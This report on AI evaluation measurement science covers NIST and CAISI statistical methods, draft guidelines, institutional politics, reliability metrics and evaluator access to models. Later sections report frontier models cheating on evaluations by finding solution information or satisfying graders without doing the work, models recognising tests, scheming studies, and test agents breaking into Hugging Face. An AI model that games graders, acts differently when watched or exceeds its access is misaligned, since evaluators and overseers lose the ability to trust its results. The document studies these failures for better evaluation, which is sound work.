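Keller and colleagues also used generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which statisticians in other fields have long relied on. Like the formula that CAISI used for DeepSeek, the simplest GLMM of test results gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, usually one that follows a bell curve. This lets an evaluator estimate performance on questions outside the test. On both real and simulated data, GLMMs gave about the same generalized accuracy as plain averages but with narrower margins of error.

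The GLMM gets its extra precision from extra assumptions. It assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, which may not be true. In the invented example, they fall into two clumps. A simple GLMM also assumes that a question that is hard for one AI model is hard for all of them. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the results. Both the GLMM and the plain formula for generalized accuracy also assume that the questions are a fair sample of some wider population. This is harder to check, because benchmark developers rarely draw their questions at random.

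GLMMs also provide information about the benchmark itself. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and language models, or the ratings were poor.

Another use is to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about tables of penguins and spotting logical fallacies. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent on any single question, but their success varied more between questions. New questions would therefore improve precision more on the penguin task than on the fallacy task, where repeated tries would help more.

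### Draft guidelines and hidden tests

AI 800-3 covers analysis, the last step of an evaluation. Its companion, the draft NIST AI 800-2, covers the whole process for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents.

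The DeepSeek evaluation shows what each part can involve. CAISI had to decide which abilities to compare and commit to a set of benchmarks. It had to fix the settings, agent software and computing budget, since each can affect the scores. In the report, it had to give margins of error and state that it had estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Without such details, another laboratory could not repeat the test or work out why its own result differed.

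CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, including some from Princeton researchers on agent reliability. By early December, NIST's list of the centre's publications still did not include a final version. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, already points readers to the draft for advice on testing agents.

Good practice cannot fix a benchmark whose questions have leaked into a model's training data. In July 2026 NIST launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have not seen. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) explains that outsiders can submit either a model or a dataset with a task. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST will publish the results. The programme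 is to grow in four phases, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, and NIST has warned against reading much into early scores from so few tasks, which cover very little of what image models do.

CAISI's partners also use hidden data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, developed it under a research agreement with CAISI and tried it on about 30 frontier models. The best model answered roughly 67% correctly. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when a question was risky and of little benefit, but found no such pattern. DualChem is also meant to measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a novice. The score is only indirect evidence of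 uplift, because a novice may misunderstand a correct answer or fail at the laboratory work. On 24 November, CAISI published separate draft guidance on measuring uplift in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests of whether an AI system works for their own purposes. The name combines "decathlon" with the initials of test, evaluation, verification and validation. A system goes through a series of "Events", which together with "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", NIST's term for units related to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. A hospital assessing software that summarises patient notes might have doctors use it for a week, log their corrections and ask them how far they trusted it. The corrections would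 give some evidence of accuracy, and the answers some evidence of trust. Such a test could suit the hospital better than any public benchmark, but its results would be hard to compare with those of a hospital that used a different test. NIST published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October.

### Working at NIST

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). That is just over 1% of what the United States spends on its national metrology laboratory. CAISI's headcount isn't reliably documented in public, but if each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

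Its projects need software engineers who can build test environments for agents, statisticians, and specialists in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Hiring them seems difficult, since NIST asked its advisory committee in March how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. Pay is one likely obstacle, because ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, far below what leading AI companies offer people with the same skills.

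Permanent federal posts normally go only to US citizens. Some jobs at CAISI probably also require a security clearance, because the agreements with developers allow classified testing. But the evaluations CAISI is mandated to lead are unclassified, so some technical posts may not require one. Foreign researchers could more realistically work with the centre through a partner organisation. CAISI has research agreements with Carnegie Mellon University, the think tank RAND and the AI evaluator METR, among others. In March 2026 it added the non-profit OpenMined, which develops ways to test AI without revealing confidential data or models.

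Instability is the bigger worry for an applicant in late 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. Other staff have left. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

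Someone who joins CAISI to do open research also risks being unable to publish it. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its AI safety reports, and the Associated Press reported in November that it was still not publishing research. The November draft on uplift shows that CAISI is still working on guidelines, but these cannot replace test results on actual models.

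ITL may be a calmer place to work, since its programmes have less to do with unreleased models and national security, but it too is subject to political influence. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 names NIST in more than 25 actions, including one to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

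## Whether metrological rigour fits frontier AI

In *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA*, Agnès Delaborde, who heads AI evaluation at LNE, asks what each principle of metrology would mean for AI. She notes that people often consider AI evaluation methods empirical and subjective. She leaves most of her questions open in the slides.

### What AI evaluation has and lacks

Delaborde asks which units and metrics AI tests should use. Most report a percentage of correct answers, which means little unless the reader knows the test, since 80% in school arithmetic and 80% in research mathematics are very different achievements. METR's "time horizon" looks more like a proper unit. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. But the result depends on METR's collection of tasks and its method, which METR has revised. Costa (2026), in *Frontier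 AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models under both versions. Where one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one, so hours on the two scales are not equivalent.

Answer keys serve as reference values in AI tests, but they rarely come with a stated uncertainty and some are wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because other researchers had found errors in them. A laboratory could not check breath analysers with reference gas that was wrong that often. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a report, have no single right answer. Another language model often grades them, and evaluators then need to compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

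Delaborde's question about reference methods is harder because AI systems and their uses are so varied. NIST's draft AI 800-2 describes good practice, as does *Best Practice* (2026) from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes. But a reference method would have to be specific enough for two laboratories to get the same result within a stated margin. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise in testing AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity problems. This is the nearest thing to a comparison between laboratories, though its aim was to develop shared methods.

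She also asks how to calibrate a simulated test bench. For a robot, the laboratory could run some of the simulated scenarios physically and record the difference in results. If a robot hits obstacles in 2% of simulated runs and 5% of matching physical ones, the simulator underestimates collisions, and the laboratory knows roughly by how much. LNE will be better able to make this comparison once it has built LE.IA Action. Calibration is harder for CAISI's imitation office software, because nobody can attack real offices to check the simulation.

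Her last question here is which factors influence a result. For a language model, they include the wording of the prompt, the tools and the amount of computing allowed. Evaluators know about many such factors but have no agreed list, and they seldom record them in anything like an uncertainty budget. The margins of error in NIST AI 800-3 cover chance variation and the choice of questions, so a model can have a narrow margin even if it does worse when someone rephrases the instructions.

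### The case for more metrology

AI safety researchers have made similar complaints. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), with contributions from Delaborde, set out research priorities after a conference with more than 100 participants. They found that current ways of assessing AI risk "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision". Tests can reward skill at taking tests, poorly predict how models behave in real use and miss abstract concepts such as deception. They argue that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins and make it clearer when a model has crossed a danger threshold.

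*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shows the problem with thresholds. Suppose a developer decides that a score of 25% on some test is cause for concern. It would be odd to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous, but a score alone doesn't help with close calls. Testing an agent on a single task can also cost hundreds of dollars in some benchmarks, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results. If a model solves 5 of 20 tasks, its score is 25%, but the 95% range runs from about 11% to 47%. This is the same dilemma as with the driver whose reading is 0.26 mg/L. The paper's statistical models narrow such ranges by using results from related tasks, which helps only if the tasks really are related.

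CAISI's own staff regard much of the groundwork as unfinished. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured. Their open questions include how well tests before release predict a model's behaviour afterwards, when one AI system can reliably grade another, and which human performance to compare against. They also ask how to combine the results of different evaluations, which CAISI already has to do when it ranks models.

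The international network has found it easier to agree on procedure. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points that the network's ten members share, including that evaluators should state their objective before testing, report enough for others to repeat the work, give uncertainties, and consider different languages and cultures. It also lists open questions. Members and industry had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to test first when money is short, or how to test whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and left open how much to publish about dangerous abilities.

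According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA advises evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only where these find something. This is sensible for a body with INESIA's uncertain budget, though a light test can miss an ability that takes effort to bring out.

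### The network drops "safety" from its name

The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK government says in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflects new priorities and will help measurement keep pace with the technology. On this reading, the new name describes what the institutes are good at. It may also help them cooperate, since governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error.

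The other reading is political. The United States had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, now CAISI, six months earlier. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI's aims in the network are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it promises to advocate for US interests.

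Both readings are probably partly right. The members have continued to study dangerous abilities, so the new name did not end safety work. But a measurement network has less reason than a safety network to say what governments should do about alarming results.

### Precise scores for the wrong thing

A test can have a tiny margin of error and still have poor construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the concept it is meant to. Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a benchmark that measures accuracy on mathematics problems while its users talk about mathematical reasoning. More precision could do harm here, because a score of 85 ± 1% looks more trustworthy than a plain 85%.

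The problem is worse for scheming, the behaviour that worries safety researchers most, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a UK AISI report which found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and had no hypotheses or control conditions, flaws that adding error bars would not fix.

Metrologists can reply that they begin by defining the measurand, so the objection is to skipping their first step. That is fair, but defining a quantity doesn't show how it relates to real-world outcomes. The legal limit for breath alcohol makes sense only because other research links alcohol to accidents, and nobody has done the equivalent research for most AI benchmarks. Metrology makes this gap easier to see, but filling it takes field studies and knowledge of the subject.

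Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, would add a more formal check. He proposes combining metrology with psychometrics, which measures mental traits through tests, and with the representational theory of measurement. In that theory, a number represents an ability only if the relations between numbers match the relations between the things measured. Numbers have a consistent order, for instance: if x is greater than y and y is greater than z, then x is greater than z. AI models need not. Suppose three models rank as follows in three fields:

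| Field (invented example) | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | A | C | B |
| Software | B | A | C |
| Mathematics | C | B | A |

If "more capable" means better in most fields, A is more capable than C, C than B, and B than A. No single score can represent this circular ranking. An average would still give each a score, but the order would depend on a choice of weights that the scores don't show. Perrier's paper outlines a research programme, so it does not yet give evaluators a procedure, but it gives them a reason to check whether an overall score makes sense before they calculate its uncertainty.

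### Reliability as a different measurand

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants want to know more than how often a system works. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, urges NIST to take the same approach to AI agents. The researchers had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and calculated twelve reliability metrics in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time, and robustness is whether it copes with faults and changed wording. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success. Safety, defined narrowly, covers how often the agent breaks set rules and how serious the violations are.

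Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how much ordinary accuracy leaves out. An agent attempts every task five times. If p is its share of successes on a task, the score for that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. Suppose one agent always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40, while another solves each of the 100 tasks in three tries out of five. Both have an accuracy of 60%. The first has a consistency of 1 and the second of only 0.04. A company could give the first agent the 60 tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

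In the later, published version of the study, Rabanser and colleagues covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research, overall reliability had barely improved. Agents mostly handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. However, recent models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules.

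The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and a language model judged the rule violations. Other tasks or programs could give different results. Still, the Princeton researchers have a good case for asking NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of testing. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. But someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how much its results vary between runs, so the test should also measure that variation.

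### Models that exploit or recognise a test

Unlike the mass of a steel weight, a model's score depends on how hard the laboratory tries to elicit its capabilities. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show what more engineering effort would achieve. A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, or find a way to pass without doing the task.

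CAISI calls the last of these cheating, meaning that a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. NIST reported that CAISI found two kinds when it searched records of its own agent tests. Some models had obtained information that revealed the solution, and others had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the intended work. Successful cheating appeared in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of the records, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. At the upper rate, it could inflate a score by almost five points, which is more than the ±3.6 points for the invented 200-question test of generalized accuracy. Adding questions would not reduce this inflation.

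UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model it checked attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was about 14%. That figure counts attempts, most of which may have failed, so it is not comparable with CAISI's. When UK AISI asked the models about the cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training matters more than ability. UK AISI reads the records by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

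Evaluators can borrow some solutions from metrology. They can make elicitation part of the measurand, so that a score describes performance with a specified set of tools and a specified budget. They can also void a run that breaks the rules, as a breath analyser voids two readings that disagree. CAISI also recommends reviewing records, closing loopholes and standardising what agents may do on each benchmark.

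But an uncertainty budget assumes that being tested does not change how a system behaves. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution mainly during them, so accurate gas analysers gave a misleading picture of emissions on the road. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions in ordinary driving. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor models in real use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Of the four objections, metrology answers this one least well. Evaluators can use statistics to describe the cheating they find, but not to put a reliable margin on what a more capable model hides.

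### Models that change faster than methods

Standards take years to agree, while developers release new models every few months. The network's first best-practice guide came out in July 2026, more than a year and a half after the network began. It covers automated tests of models with existing benchmarks, but leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). The omitted topics include much of what matters for frontier safety. The network plans to cover agents next.

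Costa's audit shows how slow and patchy measurement affects forecasts of AI progress. He collected public data on 62 models up to August 2026 to relate the computing power used in training to later ability. Only seven had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 open-weight models had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed ones had no compute estimate. Of the 71 substantive measurements in his record, 52 came from METR's programme. These are useful but not independent confirmations, because a flaw in METR's tasks could affect all of them at once.

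Costa's selection of models is incomplete, and another sample would give different percentages. Metrologists would still recognise the remedy he proposes. When an institute replaces a standard, it compares the old and new ones on the same objects so that earlier measurements remain usable. Costa wants benchmark developers to compare old and new versions in the same way, using a panel of models chosen to cover the whole range of scores. He estimates that detecting a 10% distortion between two versions would take about 23 to 31 shared models, assuming the data are as noisy as now. The two comparisons he examined had seven and six shared models.

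Open-weight models would be good candidates for such a panel, because a laboratory can keep an exact copy long after a company has withdrawn its closed models. Even a fixed copy can give varying answers, since small differences in how computers carry out calculations can change the output. Laboratories would therefore also need to fix the software and repeat the runs. The panel would allow a benchmark to change every year without making last year's results worthless, although it would not make committees any faster.

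### Access to models and companies

An outside laboratory that tests only a finished model may miss the most important risks, however good its statistics. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in internal use. The example is strong, although Apollo stands to gain from the argument because it tests models for scheming and is becoming an embedded evaluator.

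Companies have started to grant such access. In a pilot from February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six have company equipment, desks and internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

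Neither METR nor CAISI yet combines deep access with secure independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. A public institute's position can be more secure. LNE, for example, checks breath analysers under a legal appointment, and the manufacturers cannot dismiss it. For frontier AI, however, CAISI's access also depends on voluntary agreements, and political appointees may influence what it publishes.

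Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests combining them by having evaluators try to confirm or refute developers' specific safety claims. Suppose a company claims that it monitors all internal uses of a model. An evaluator who draws 300 uses at random and finds every one monitored can be 95% confident that the company misses fewer than 1%. To draw the sample, the evaluator needs a complete list of uses, which only an insider can get. The evaluator also has to know that 30 uses would be too few, since finding all 30 monitored would still be compatible with the company missing almost one use in ten.
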